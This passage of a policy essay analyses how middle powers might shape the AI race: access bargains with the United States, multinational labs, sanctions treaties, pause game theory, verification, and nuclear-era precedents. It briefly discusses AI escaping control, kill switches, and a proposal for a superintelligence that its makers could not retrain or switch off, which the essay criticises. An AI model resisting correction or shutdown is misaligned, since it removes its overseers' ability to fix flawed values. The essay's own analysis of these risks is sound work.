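Leicht fears what middle powers might do if they become weak. He argues that AI could take jobs from a country such as Germany and move the income to American companies that the German government can't easily tax. The country might then be unable to pay for welfare just as more people needed it. Governments in steep decline take risks they would otherwise avoid, and some of them have the means to disrupt AI development. So countries with secure access to AI, and a workable plan for using it, should make the world more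 stable.

Leicht describes several desperate measures. The Netherlands could restrict exports of ASML's machines. A large group of countries could regulate AI so heavily that the labs lost foreign revenue and investors became less ambitious. Already hostile governments might sabotage data centres. Countries might also attack their neighbours because a new technology had given them a temporary advantage or because they thought their chance to compete was ending.

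So far there is little evidence of such desperation. The June cut-off led to diplomacy and subsidies, but it was a very mild test. Leicht himself says using the chip supply chain to halt AI would be economically suicidal, and expects a government to try it only if the next few years go badly.

Not all of these measures would clearly raise catastrophic risk. Barnett and Scher, who favour an international halt, might welcome a Dutch refusal to sell. A sudden refusal during a crisis would be less welcome than an agreed slowdown, because the United States might threaten the supplier or rush to finish a system with the chips it had. Leicht's argument is strongest for sabotage and war, which are dangerous whatever the right pace of AI.

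To avoid desperation, a country needs access, tax revenue and time to adapt, none of which requires its own frontier lab. Leicht complains that safety campaigners have hesitated to support European models and data centres because they fear adding another competitor to the race. He thinks there is a sound economic case against building the models, so he and the campaigners may often reach the same conclusion about them. They are more likely to disagree about data centres, which can secure access without creating a competitor.

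### Governments that wake up

Middle powers must take superintelligence seriously before they can prepare for it. Forethought sees this as a drawback because alarmed governments might speed up AI development through efforts like South Korea's planned frontier project.

A government that never trains a model can still speed up frontier AI development if it becomes convinced that AI matters. Leicht points out that almost any good plan for an American ally involves importing something from the United States, so greater awareness of AI's importance would make allies keener to buy. Their spending would help fund American labs' next round of research. Awareness seems more likely to hasten superintelligence this way than by prompting a new lab in Seoul or Paris, but these purchases are also harder to object to because they could lead to better hospitals.

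### How smaller wars could matter

Forethought lists war as a danger of a world with many strong states. Most research on AI and war is about the United States and China, but Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, studied all the other kinds of war: wars between smaller states, wars between a great power and a smaller state, civil wars, proxy wars and conflicts with armed groups. They asked whether more of these wars would make three disasters more likely as AI improves.

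| Disaster | Route from smaller wars | Judgement as AI advances | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great-power war | Great powers back opposite sides and get drawn in | Somewhat likely to raise the risk | Surer of direction than size |
| Great-power war | Disinformation and changing alliances destroy trust | Likely to raise instability | Surer of direction than size |
| Great-power war | Armies test AI weapons and rivals copy them | Faster arms racing likely; more war plausible | Widest gap between direction and size |
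| Catastrophic terrorism | Fighters take battlefield skills elsewhere | Highly likely to make attacks more successful | Moderate |
| Catastrophic terrorism | AI helps people plan attacks | Likely to raise attempts and success | Moderate |
| Catastrophic terrorism | AI helps armed groups work together | Realistic possibility | Low |
| Loss of control | Armies deploy unreliable AI in a hurry | Plausible but highly conditional | Not rated |
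| Loss of control | Weak governments hand decisions to AI | Plausible, depends on the country | Not rated |
| Loss of control | War makes failures hard to spot and stop | Plausible but the most speculative | Not rated |

On the British intelligence scale that the paper uses, "highly likely" means a probability of roughly 80–90%. Here, that is the probability that attacks become more successful at all, so the increase could be tiny. Kempkey and colleagues didn't estimate the risk from great-power war, so they can't compare it with the risk from smaller wars. They conclude only that researchers shouldn't assume smaller wars are unimportant.

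The evidence also varies by route. Cartel drone attacks in Mexico rose from 5 in 2020 to 260 in the first half of 2023, which shows how quickly armed groups can adopt a military technology, though what has spread so far is human skill, not advanced AI. The record on great-power war is less alarming, since the Cold War had dozens of proxy wars and none led to direct war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Kempkey and colleagues reply that leaders in those crises had hours to think and reliable ways to talk, and that autonomous weapons and faked videos could remove both. That is possible, but AI could also give leaders earlier warning and make faked evidence easier to detect.

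The paper measures the effect of more wars, not of stronger middle powers. It counts against stronger middle powers only if their strength makes wars more common, and that strength might instead deter attackers. The paper's central assumption, that capable AI will reach smaller states or armed groups, is more useful here because every route depends on it. A Korean memory factory does little to spread capable AI to these groups, but a French or Korean lab that published the weights of a near-frontier model would do much more, provided the model was better than the Chinese ones anyone can already download.

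### Forethought's bargain

Forethought wants liberal democracies such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to help the United States compete with China and to insist on access to frontier AI in return. It says American companies should sell to them on the same terms as to American customers, and that these countries' armed forces should get comparable access.

Access to frontier AI might be enough to keep middle powers prosperous. Producing most goods with AI still requires factories, skilled workers, suppliers and trusted brands, and most of these are outside the United States. If competition forces labs to sell AI cheaply, the owners of the factories and brands may keep much of the gain. This argument would fail if American companies used AI and robots to build the factories at home.

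Forethought suggests several ways to make the guarantee hold, and most of them would also affect the race.

| Method | How it protects access | Probable effect on racing |
|---|---|---|
| Host secure data centres | Labs promise access and gain bargaining power at home | Speeds it up if electricity is scarce |
| Use American AI widely | Cutting off customers becomes expensive | Gives labs more revenue for research |
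| Invest in labs once they are listed | Labs guarantee access in return for money | Gives labs more money for research |
| Support US foreign policy | Washington gains from having strong allies | Little direct effect |
| Build ties with China | A second supplier makes threats believable | Could strengthen the nearest rival |
| Install kill switches in US data centres | Allies can retaliate if access ends | Could stop a race, or start a war |

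The kill switches are for a later stage, when governments fully understand what superintelligence could do. They solve a problem with the bargain, which is that the United States could stop needing its allies once it had superintelligence and then break its promise. Allies could also use the switches to shut down an AI system that had escaped control. But the United States would have to give foreigners the power to destroy its most valuable industry, and a false alarm or a hacker might trigger a switch.

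Forethought argues that if the United States were about to dominate everyone anyway, allies should demand a pause or, failing that, a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries or take away their sovereignty. This promise would be binding only if Americans could not retrain, switch off or replace the system. Forethought concedes that this might mean handing power to AI permanently, which might look insane to the United States. This arrangement could prevent American tyranny by guaranteeing that humans lose control, and nobody could correct the system's values if they turned out to be slightly wrong.

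The bargain is mainly meant to prevent domination. It would discourage allies from building rival models, which should reduce racing a little, but in exchange for access, those allies would supply the chips, power and money that make American labs faster.

### The threat to turn to China

Allies have a weak position in this bargain if they have no alternative, so Forethought wants them to be ready to send semiconductor equipment and chips to China instead of the United States. They would do this if the United States refused them adequate access and China offered it. Forethought acknowledges that no government would consider this today.

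Threatening to supply China instead of the United States could itself intensify the race. Washington would believe the threat only if allies already had working relationships with Chinese buyers. American officials might respond by stockpiling memory chips, funding substitutes and trying to reach superintelligence before their suppliers could switch.

Carrying it out would probably be worse. South Korea could strengthen China fastest, because it already makes the high-bandwidth memory that Huawei lacks. Dutch EUV machines would matter more in the long run, but Chinese chipmakers would need years to learn to use them. Formal models disagree about the consequences of a closer race. The model by Stafford and colleagues, in which a hostile laggard gambles on an unsafe system, seems closest to the relationship between Washington and Beijing.

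The threat might still do good if it worked and allies never had to act on it. Allies with guaranteed access would have less reason to build their own models or to fear an American victory. But those benefits depend on China remaining a believable alternative for years, and a crisis could force allies to decide whether to carry out a threat they had meant as a bluff.

Allies could threaten to stop selling to both great powers, which would slow AI development. This is less dangerous than threatening to switch customers, which would keep most of the chips in use and make the two leaders more equal. Middle powers also need a deal with China less than the essay implies, since they can download Chinese models three months behind the frontier without giving Beijing anything. This makes an American cut-off less frightening, at least while Chinese companies keep publishing their weights.

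### A shared laboratory that adds a competitor

Several countries could build a model together instead of bargaining for access to American ones. People often call this a "CERN for AI", after the particle physics laboratory near Geneva whose member states share the costs. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* cites a Simon Institute count of 14 prominent proposals that use the label and finds that they mean quite different things by it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists some possibilities: a shared computer for any large research project, a lab that trains frontier models, a lab that works on public goods such as clean energy, and a lab that studies how to control AI. Of these, only the frontier lab would directly add a competitor, and only if existing labs carried on as before.

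In *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, Abecassis, Barry and colleagues (2025) propose a lab of this kind. The 29 signatories include the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio. Countries with some AI strength, which the paper calls "bridge powers", would pool their chips, researchers and data to reach the frontier. The lab would have a few main sites, and its managers could act without every member's agreement. Members would share the resulting models under licence. The plan would not restrict American or Chinese labs.

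The proposal's figures make this look easier than it is. It observes that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers either come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. This includes anyone born in France who now works for Google in California, so it shows where a lab might recruit but not who would come. The cost estimates are about $7 billion for a leading training run in 2028 and $21 billion for a leading cluster. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, puts the whole effort at about $500 billion over four years:

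- $275–300 billion for three million advanced chips and the data centres to run them
- $80 billion in subsidies and payments to keep voters on side
- $65 billion for staff, including up to hundreds of millions of dollars for each founder
- $25 billion to rent computing power until the new data centres open
- $25 billion to buy existing companies' teams and technology

The rest is mainly for electricity and access to foreign coding agents. Leicht calls these figures informed guesses, but they are probably closer to the true cost than the price of one cluster is, because a newcomer has to pay for failed experiments and persuade researchers to give up valuable shares. Three million such chips would have almost four times the computing capacity that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had in 2025.

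The lab would also need American permission to buy the chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", in which members would withhold lithography machines and other supplies that American labs need if Washington blocked the sale. He thinks Europe, Canada and Australia would be the most likely founders, since Washington could probably tempt Britain, Japan and South Korea away with better offers. He doubts that any of this will happen. If it did, the members would be using their strongest leverage to start their own lab, and would have little left to get American labs to be cautious.

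Abecassis and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which a responsible lab attracts the best researchers and other labs have to become more responsible to compete for them. OpenAI's founders had a similar hope, and their company became one of Google's main rivals. A multinational lab would have less need for profit, but its member governments would fund it because they fear dependence, and their board may not choose to pause when the lab falls behind.

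The shared lab could also fail without much harm to safety. If it stayed well behind the frontier, it would give members a fallback and put little competitive pressure on anyone. Leicht considers this a poor use of money because followers can't easily learn from the best American models if the United States restricts them, and countries can just buy access if it doesn't. He may underrate the value of a mediocre model that nobody can switch off, but a modest national model could provide that for far less than $500 billion.

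### A shared laboratory that replaces the others

*Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) instead proposes a consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Member states would ban everyone else from large training runs. *Taking control* (2023) makes the same proposal and argues that the ban would let researchers work on controlling AI without getting caught in a race.

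The consortium would first try to build models that are as capable as existing ones and that it could prove safe. It would then make them slightly more capable, and stop whenever the proof failed. Scientists would work in isolated groups on computers cut off from the internet, perhaps in Singapore, which has good relations with both great powers. Since nobody yet knows how to prove that a capable model is safe, the consortium might spend years on its first step, which people who fear loss of control would see as an advantage.

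Enforcement would be very hard. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 training operations, a hundredth of California's threshold. Under the assumptions used earlier for training runs, about 80 Nvidia H100 chips could reach that limit in a year. The consortium would have to lower it further as algorithms improved. The researchers explicitly leave aside whether governments would agree to the proposal, and they acknowledge that one secretive institution might make slower progress on safety than many independent groups.

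Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) describes a compromise that might appeal more to Washington. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would found a joint project and ban all other frontier training on their territory. The United States would have 52% of the votes, but the biggest decisions, such as what goals to give the AI, would need a two-thirds majority and the agreement of at least five founders besides the United States. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights. The proposal is based on Intelsat, the satellite organisation founded in 1964. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) treats Intelsat as proof that countries can jointly build a technology with great commercial and strategic value.

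This project would end the race among American companies but not the one with China. It would pay for training runs three to ten times larger than otherwise planned, and Forethought accepts that this would bring AGI sooner. In return, the project would have a bigger lead and could pause for a few months at a dangerous moment. China could join later or receive benefits for giving up frontier training, but it might do neither. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped set up a rival network, Intersputnik, in 1971.

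The two kinds of shared lab should therefore have opposite effects on racing. A lab that joins the existing ones adds a competitor if it succeeds, while one that replaces them removes competitors but concentrates power in whoever controls it. *A CERN for AI is a distraction* observes that the replacement version would help safety but is unrealistic, and that the version governments might fund would do little for safety. Merging the leading companies would be much harder than opening a new institute, and even Mistral would probably resist.

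Seeking a joint project with the United States could also create a rival to it. Forethought suggests that democracies could threaten to build an "Airbus for AGI" that would cut corners or sell its weights to China unless the United States agreed to a joint project. Washington would take the threat seriously only if the lab were already making progress. If the talks then failed, the race would have another competitor that had already threatened to act recklessly.

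## Proposals for a coalition that restrains the great powers

A shared laboratory that replaced all the others could open only if the United States and China agreed. Some researchers assume that neither government will accept limits at first, and want middle powers to form a coalition strong enough to change their minds.

### Three ways for a race to end

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, published in December 2025, rests on the assumption that once AI systems do most of the work of AI research, the country with the best system also improves fastest, so its lead keeps growing until it has a decisive strategic advantage. The great powers expect this, so they race. Unless governments agree to stop, the race is likely to end in one of three ways: one power permanently dominates everyone else, people permanently lose control of an AI system, or a power that is about to lose attacks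 the leader's AI programme and starts a major war.

War is most likely if the lagging country can see how far behind it is. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, suggests that AI would probably take off slowly enough for China to notice an American lead. But Chinese officials might track American progress accurately and still misjudge its effects. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) had already argued that the race is self-defeating, because the belief driving it, that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage, also gives rivals a reason to fight over it.

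The argument is weaker if nobody can get such an advantage. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) points out that the leader would have to protect itself almost completely from retaliation, which may be technically impossible. Without that protection, it might become very rich but still be unable to dictate to a nuclear power. This outcome could still be bad for middle powers, because they would lose diplomatic influence if American or Chinese companies automated much of their economies.

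### The Vassal's Wager

Most middle powers can neither win this race nor stop it alone, so many will be tempted by what *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls the Vassal's Wager, an alliance with one superpower in the hope that it wins. The wager succeeds only if the patron gets overwhelming AI first, keeps control of it and avoids a war. As an invented example, if the chances of these were 60%, 80% and 80%, the wager would succeed about 38% of the time. Even if it succeeded, the ally would have no defence if the patron then treated it badly.

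Patrons would also struggle to make credible promises of good treatment. Patell and Guest study American promises to adversaries, but much of their reasoning applies to allies. A government usually keeps its word partly because breaking it would damage its trade or reputation, and a country with a decisive advantage might need neither. Its leaders or their aims could change once it had that advantage. An aggressive government would make the same promises as a restrained one, since both would want other countries to stay calm until then.

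The 38% makes the wager look worse than it is, because a war or a loss of control would harm neutral countries too. An alliance mainly affects who wins and how the winner treats the ally. The alliance also speeds up the race, as Forethought's bargain does, and the ally gives up other partners. In Chatham House's version, a fully aligned state gets access, security and lower costs but doesn't join other middle powers to gain collective leverage, so there won't be a coalition if most countries choose this.

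### A treaty that starts without the superpowers

An alternative to the wager, from the same researchers, is a treaty that middle powers would sign first. Members would accept limits and inspections on their own AI work. They would also put pressure on all non-members by ending sales of AI hardware and software to them and restricting imports of their AI services.

Penalties would rise as an outsider's AI research became more dangerous, from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and complete economic isolation. The treaty would tie each penalty to a published red line, so the outsider would know in advance what would trigger it. All members would impose the penalties together, which would force the outsider to spread any retaliation over the whole coalition. In extreme cases, members would treat dangerous AI research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack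 and claim a right of self-defence.

None of this would take effect until the signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Until then, a government could sign without giving anything up or provoking anyone. As the coalition grew, staying outside would put a country at a greater disadvantage. Eventually, either superpower could seriously harm the other by joining, since the one left outside would face the rest of the world alone.

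The import restrictions would hurt members from the first day. In June 2026, allied governments lost access to two American models for 18 days and asked for it to be restored. Under the treaty, they would themselves block many more American and Chinese services for as long as the two powers stayed outside it.

### Who would have to sign

The table uses rounded IMF and UN estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

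| Members | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Treaty starts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada, Australia | 30% | 9% | No |
| Those six and India | 34% | 27% | Yes |
| Those six, Indonesia, Pakistan and Nigeria | 32% | 19% | No |
| Those six, Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil | 34% | 21% | Yes |
| EU and India only | 22% | 23% | Yes |

The rich democracies pass the GDP test easily but need about 885 million more people, which India alone could provide. Without India, the US or China, they would need at least four more countries, because adding the three most populous of the rest would leave them just short. One of those three, Pakistan, buys most of its weapons from China.

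The treaty's threshold has a weakness, because the EU and India could bring the treaty into force by themselves. They would control ASML's lithography machines but not South Korean memory, Japanese materials or Taiwanese chip factories. A threshold based on supplies that the superpowers can't quickly replace would fit the plan better, although it would give a few rich countries even more of the power.

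Taipei Times (2026) makes a more optimistic case for a general alliance of the EU, India, Japan, Canada, Brazil, Australia and the UK, which it says could rival American and Chinese influence. Those members would pass both tests. But the article also calls the EU an "incomplete" superpower because of its history and institutions. This treaty would require the EU to embargo its main ally.

### Keeping members in

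A member that left would regain access to American models and markets. If the others stayed in, it would still benefit from slower AI development, so even a government that believed in the treaty would be tempted to leave. Washington could also offer each member a separate deal.

Recent trade disputes suggest that many would accept. When the United States announced tariffs on imports worldwide, most countries sought exemptions and China was almost alone in retaliating, according to *Economic Power, Industrial Readiness and Deterrence* (Buehrer and Forman, 2026). *Game Over* (2025) describes a trade-war game in which the teams playing Europe and North America repeatedly calmed security disputes to keep trade talks going. Governments might behave differently if they thought their survival was at stake, but Japan and South Korea also depend on American troops to survive.

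One of the treaty's designers concedes that the first version doesn't deal with American pressure on individual members, and suggests very heavy penalties for leaving. Such penalties would also make governments slower to join. The designer's main answer is that Washington could hardly tempt leaders who believed that an all-powerful United States would dismantle their state even if superintelligence went as well as possible. No government has publicly taken that view.

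Leicht attributes the proposal to the organisations Conjecture and ControlAI and calls it honest about what stopping the superpowers would take. But he considers it an "outright impossible sell" because it has no off-ramps, rewards defectors and needs countries with very different politics to act together. He thinks it could add to the backlash against safety campaigners just by becoming well known.

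The activation threshold partly answers the complaint about off-ramps, since countries give up little at first by signing and the milder penalties come before the harsh ones. Leicht is probably right about the period after activation, because a country that had joined an embargo of both superpowers could not easily become a trusted supplier again. His political judgement also fits the events of 2026, when the middle powers that signed the Paris Call agreed to neither sanctions nor a shared limit on risk. A serious AI accident might make them more willing to accept such measures.

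### What an embargo could and couldn't stop

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* itself predicts that superpowers would replace Dutch, Taiwanese and South Korean suppliers within "a handful of years". That may be too pessimistic about EUV machines, which a rival might need a decade to copy. The bigger problem is that an embargo leaves existing chips running, and the leading labs already have far more of them than one large training run needs.

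Better algorithms would also make up for missing chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the number of operations needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. Three years at that rate would help as much as 27 times as many chips. Labs need chips to discover better algorithms, so an embargo would probably slow this progress too, but would not stop it.

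Sanctions could also cause the war that the treaty is supposed to prevent. An embargo on both superpowers might leave China further behind and give it more reason to attack, because the United States already has most of the world's AI chips and its own memory maker. Announcing that American labs had crossed a red line could have a similar effect, because Beijing would take it as a sign that time was running out.

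The self-defence clause is even more dangerous. The target of a strike would see it as the start of a war, whatever the treaty called it. Britain and France have nuclear weapons, but the 2025 paper concedes that nuclear threats would be a very unreliable deterrent here. The red lines would be vague, and nuclear threats can't escalate in small steps as sanctions can.

A critic of the treaty objected that leaders who expected superintelligence within two to five years would accept enormous economic losses to get it first. The designer replied that the treaty includes extreme measures for this reason. Economic penalties might slow the superpowers enough for middle powers to prepare a serious military deterrent, which the designer thinks would have a good chance of working. A coalition that forms early might succeed through trade alone, but one that forms late would have to threaten war against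 at least one nuclear superpower.

### A treaty led by Washington and Beijing

In November 2025 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published a draft treaty by Scher and colleagues that would begin with the two superpowers. The superpowers would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, and bring in all other countries. The middle-power treaty could borrow this draft's rules on training, chips and research, so the two plans differ mainly over which countries act first.

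The draft bans training runs above 10^24 operations, the same limit that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for their consortium. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors. Within 120 days, every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to move to a declared site. At the 40% efficiency assumed earlier, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, so anyone cheating could do little with a cluster small enough to keep privately. The draft also bans research into better algorithms, which would otherwise make small clusters dangerous within years.

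Middle powers would have little say in the superpowers' treaty. The United States and China would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could amend the treaty for everyone, and each would have a veto. The council might later admit countries with particular leverage over AI, which gives the Netherlands and South Korea a reason to protect their chokepoints. A country that left would have to give a year's notice and surrender its large computing clusters. If it then tried to build superintelligence, members could sabotage or bomb its data centres as a last resort. This treaty therefore also has a self-defence clause, but one that would mostly threaten weaker countries.

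National AI projects would also have to shrink. In six months, the chips that South Korea rented for each team in its contest could perform about 14 times the permitted number of operations. Scher and colleagues think such limits are necessary because a halt by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before another country caught up. Every middle power that approaches the frontier would shorten that time. MIRI argues elsewhere that a halt doesn't need every country, as long as its members control advanced chips, chip factories and cloud access. Even a treaty between the United States and China would therefore need help from the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan.

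Scher and colleagues admit that neither superpower is worried enough to sign. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, saw little evidence in June of any AI arms control agreement between them. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes Plan A, a milder proposal from the AI Futures Project for a verified slowdown by the United States and China. It would let companies in several countries keep moving slowly towards superintelligence, perhaps over a decade.

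### When a great power would choose to pause

A superpower might also pause out of self-interest. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, each of two states chooses whether to race or pause. A state that wins after racing has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe for both. A state that pauses takes full precautions and moves more slowly, but can still win. A safe victory is worth 1, and a catastrophe is worth −C to each state, so C measures how bad losing control would be. A state prefers to pause alongside a paused rival if

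C ≥ (W/0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × q − 1.

Here W is the winner's advantage, from 0 to 1, B is the benefit of racing's extra speed, and q is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. If the rival races, the condition for pausing alone is

C ≥ (0.85W/0.15) × (e^B − 1) × q − 1.

The table applies these formulas with W = 1, so that the winner takes everything, and B = 1.5, the value in the paper's first example.

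| A state's chance of winning if both pause | C needed to pause with its rival | C needed to pause alone |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0 | 0 |
| 73% | 0.4 | 4.3 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 27% | 2.8 | 13.4 |
| 5% | 3.9 | 17.8 |

In an even contest, both states race if C is below 1.6 and both pause if it is above 8.9. In between, each will pause if it trusts the other to pause. In a very uneven contest, the leader pauses whatever the value of C, but the laggard keeps racing unless losing control would be about four times as bad as winning is good.

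Roussel and colleagues' model doesn't include a coalition, but a fixed penalty for racing is easy to add. If the contest is even and C is 1, a penalty worth about 7% of a safe victory would make a joint pause stable, and one worth 22% would make each state pause whatever its rival did. Sanctions could plausibly exceed 7% of the value of an ordinary commercial lead. But if the winner gained permanent control of the world, the coalition might never be able to impose a large enough penalty.

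Persuasion could have the same effect as the smaller penalty. If both governments came to believe that C was 1.6 instead of 1, a joint pause would be stable without sanctions. Roussel and colleagues think that concern is growing, and cite opinion polls, warnings from researchers and the founding of safety institutes. This is better evidence of concern among scientists and voters than among the two leaders who would have to decide. Middle powers with good AI testers might influence those leaders by documenting how AI systems escape control.

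They could also make victory less valuable. If the loser kept 30% of what the winner got, the two figures for an even contest would fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to 0.8 and 5.9. Countries with strong industries and defences might help do this without building a frontier model. More competitors would probably have the opposite effect. Roussel and colleagues expect extra competitors to leave less room for a pause, though their model has only two states.

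### Inspectors, suppliers and hosts

A pause would need reliable checks, and middle powers could make these easier to carry out. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed between a leading country and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower would need 12 months of secret work to catch up. But both countries keep adding chips during the pause, so after two years the follower would need less than six months. As the pause continues, the leader has less time to respond to a secret project, and deterring one requires more monitoring.

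In Gan's main example, the necessary monitoring becomes too expensive after 18.9 months. At half the cost, the pause could last 31.8 months, and at double the cost it could never begin. Even 31.8 months is only about half the five-year pause in Plan A. The figures depend on assumed payoffs, but they point to a clear task for middle powers, which is to make cheating easier to detect.

Suppliers could start by sharing their sales records. Scher and colleagues expect that even a secret government project would have bought its chips through traceable channels at some point. Dutch and South Korean companies know where they delivered their machines and memory, so their records could expose a factory that made more chips than it declared. The companies could also deliver less during a pause. New chips shorten the warning time in Gan's model, so this should give both sides more time to respond. Control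 over these supplies might be more useful for maintaining a pause that both superpowers want than for forcing them into one.

Inspectors from third countries could ease the fear of espionage. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, but a government may worry more that a rival's inspectors will copy its methods. A Swiss or Singaporean inspector could examine American training logs and tell Beijing only whether the training broke the rules. But the most experienced government testers are British, and Britain is a close American ally, so China might prefer a mixed team in which British specialists trained and worked alongside inspectors from countries it trusts more.

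Neutral countries could also hold chips as a guarantee. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips somewhere it has little control and use them over the internet. If it broke its promise not to threaten other countries' survival, the host could seize or destroy the chips. Scher and colleagues mention a similar arrangement for countries that leave their treaty. But a United States with overwhelming AI might take the chips back by force or no longer need them. The host would also have to be ready to destroy the chips at once, and few small countries would dare to do that to a superpower.

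## What nuclear history suggests

No coalition of smaller countries ever forced the United States or the Soviet Union to give up nuclear weapons. But Britain and France built their own bombs, Ireland started the campaign that led to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), and Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan abandoned weapons programmes. How much we can learn about AI from these decisions depends on how closely AI resembles nuclear weapons.

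### Britain and France build their own

Britain did the most to speed up the American bomb programme before it had its own bomb. In July 1941, Britain's MAUD Committee finished two reports on building an atomic bomb and sent them to Washington, where the official responsible for uranium research put them in a safe. Marcus Oliphant, a committee member, then travelled there to argue for action. A history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, credits British information with leading to the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. British scientists joined the project in 1943. One of them, Klaus Fuchs, passed details of the plutonium bomb to Moscow, so British participation probably helped both superpowers.

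In 1946 Congress banned sharing atomic information with foreign countries, including Britain. British ministers decided in January 1947 to build a bomb anyway. Atomic Archive's *Britain Goes Nuclear* dates the country's first test to October 1952 and its first successful hydrogen bomb to November 1957. In 1958 Congress changed the law and nuclear cooperation resumed. Britain's progress had impressed American officials, but the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made them keener to have capable allies.

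Britain also gained a seat at the talks that produced the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests. But the bomb did not make it independent of the United States. In 1956, four years after Britain's first test, American financial pressure forced it to withdraw from Suez, and from the 1960s it bought its submarine missiles from the United States. National prestige was an important motive for building the hydrogen bomb, according to RUSI's *A Very British Nuclear Conspiracy*, and Suez strengthened that motive.

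France tested its first bomb in February 1960. It had more freedom than Britain to defy Washington, and in 1966 it left NATO's joint military command. Britain helped to negotiate limits on nuclear weapons, but France rejected them, refusing to sign the test ban and staying out of the NPT until 1992.

British and French nuclear weapons do not seem to have sped up the superpowers' buildup much. President Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950, after the first Soviet test and before any British one. The United States already had about 18,000 warheads in 1960, while Britain and France never had more than roughly 500 each. The smaller arsenals did hinder arms control. In the early 1980s, Soviet negotiators wanted to count British and French missiles alongside American ones, which helped block an agreement on medium-range missiles.

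The British case supports the claim that a country cut off from American AI can regain access by building its own model. This would work only if the model were valuable to Washington even when American models were better. A crude bomb can destroy a city even when other countries have thousands of better ones. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI has no comparable threshold, because its strategic value increases continuously with capability. A French or Korean model several months behind the frontier would therefore give its owner much less bargaining power than Britain had in 1958.

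### Ireland's resolution and the superpowers' treaty

Ireland's foreign minister, Frank Aiken, launched his campaign at the UN General Assembly on 19 September 1958. He wanted the nuclear powers to stop supplying nuclear weapons to others, and all other countries to promise not to acquire them. He admitted this would require a much greater sacrifice from larger non-nuclear countries than from small ones like his own (the Wilson Center has the speech).

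Western governments were hostile at first because the United States wanted to share nuclear weapons within NATO. The Wilson Center's *The Aiken Factor* describes how Aiken withdrew his draft that October and asked only for a vote on a paragraph about the dangers of more nuclear states. It passed by 37 votes to none, with 44 abstentions. American diplomats also objected that nobody could verify whether Moscow had given weapons to its allies' armies, according to a telegram in the National Security Archive.

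The United States voted for the first Irish resolution, which the General Assembly passed in 1959, but abstained on the next one in 1960. That November, the State Department was "disturbed" that Britain and other allies didn't see how much the new resolution could restrict NATO. Britain decided to abstain too, partly to avoid the appearance of a split.

American policy changed again under President Kennedy. By October 1961 Washington was asking its allies to support an amended version, but most refused, according to a telegram to the US State Department (1961). Irish diplomats then found wording that avoided the question of NATO's weapons, and the General Assembly adopted the resolution unanimously in December. A Swedish draft also passed in committee that autumn, by 57 votes to 12, but the United States, Britain and France opposed it. The Irish text, which both superpowers could accept,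 became the basis of the NPT.

The treaty took another seven years to negotiate and opened for signature on 1 July 1968. Scholars disagree about why the superpowers came to want it. Coe and Vaynman argue that the superpowers colluded to stop the spread of nuclear weapons because it had disrupted their alliances. In their account, the superpowers could coerce a few countries only because most complied voluntarily. In a discussion published by ISSF, a forum on international security, Nuti gives more weight to Soviet fears about West Germany and to the growing equality of the two arsenals. Ireland caused none of these changes, but its campaign had produced an acceptable text before the superpowers were ready to negotiate.

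The non-nuclear countries won a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate disarmament in good faith. *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Mexican Amendments* (Burr, 2018) presents American documents that trace this promise to a fear of permanent "second class status". The promise did little to slow the superpowers, whose combined arsenals grew from about 40,000 warheads in 1968 to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, which gave the other members some leverage over its renewal. They lost that leverage in 1995, when the US delegation secured an unlimited extension, as *A subtle call to greatness* recounts.

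The treaty probably limited the number of nuclear states. A speaker at the United Nations' *First Committee, 1056th Meeting* (1959) cited American press reports that at least twelve more countries could start producing nuclear weapons in about five years. The Irish Times' *Nuclear threat is more real than at any time since second World War* (2025) reports that only four countries have joined the five recognised nuclear powers since the treaty took effect. The treaty doesn't explain the whole difference, because many countries that could have built a bomb had little desire to.

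The Irish campaign suggests that middle powers can usefully draft an AI agreement before the great powers want one, but it is a poor precedent for forcing an agreement on them. An AI treaty like the NPT would mainly stop middle powers from building frontier models, while the United States and China could continue to race. For such a treaty to work, both governments would also have to fear the spread of AI more than they value selling or sharing it. At present, the US government promotes AI exports and Chinese companies publish their models' weights.

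### Three countries that gave up

Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all had the scientists and industry for a serious weapons programme.

| | Sweden | South Korea | Taiwan |
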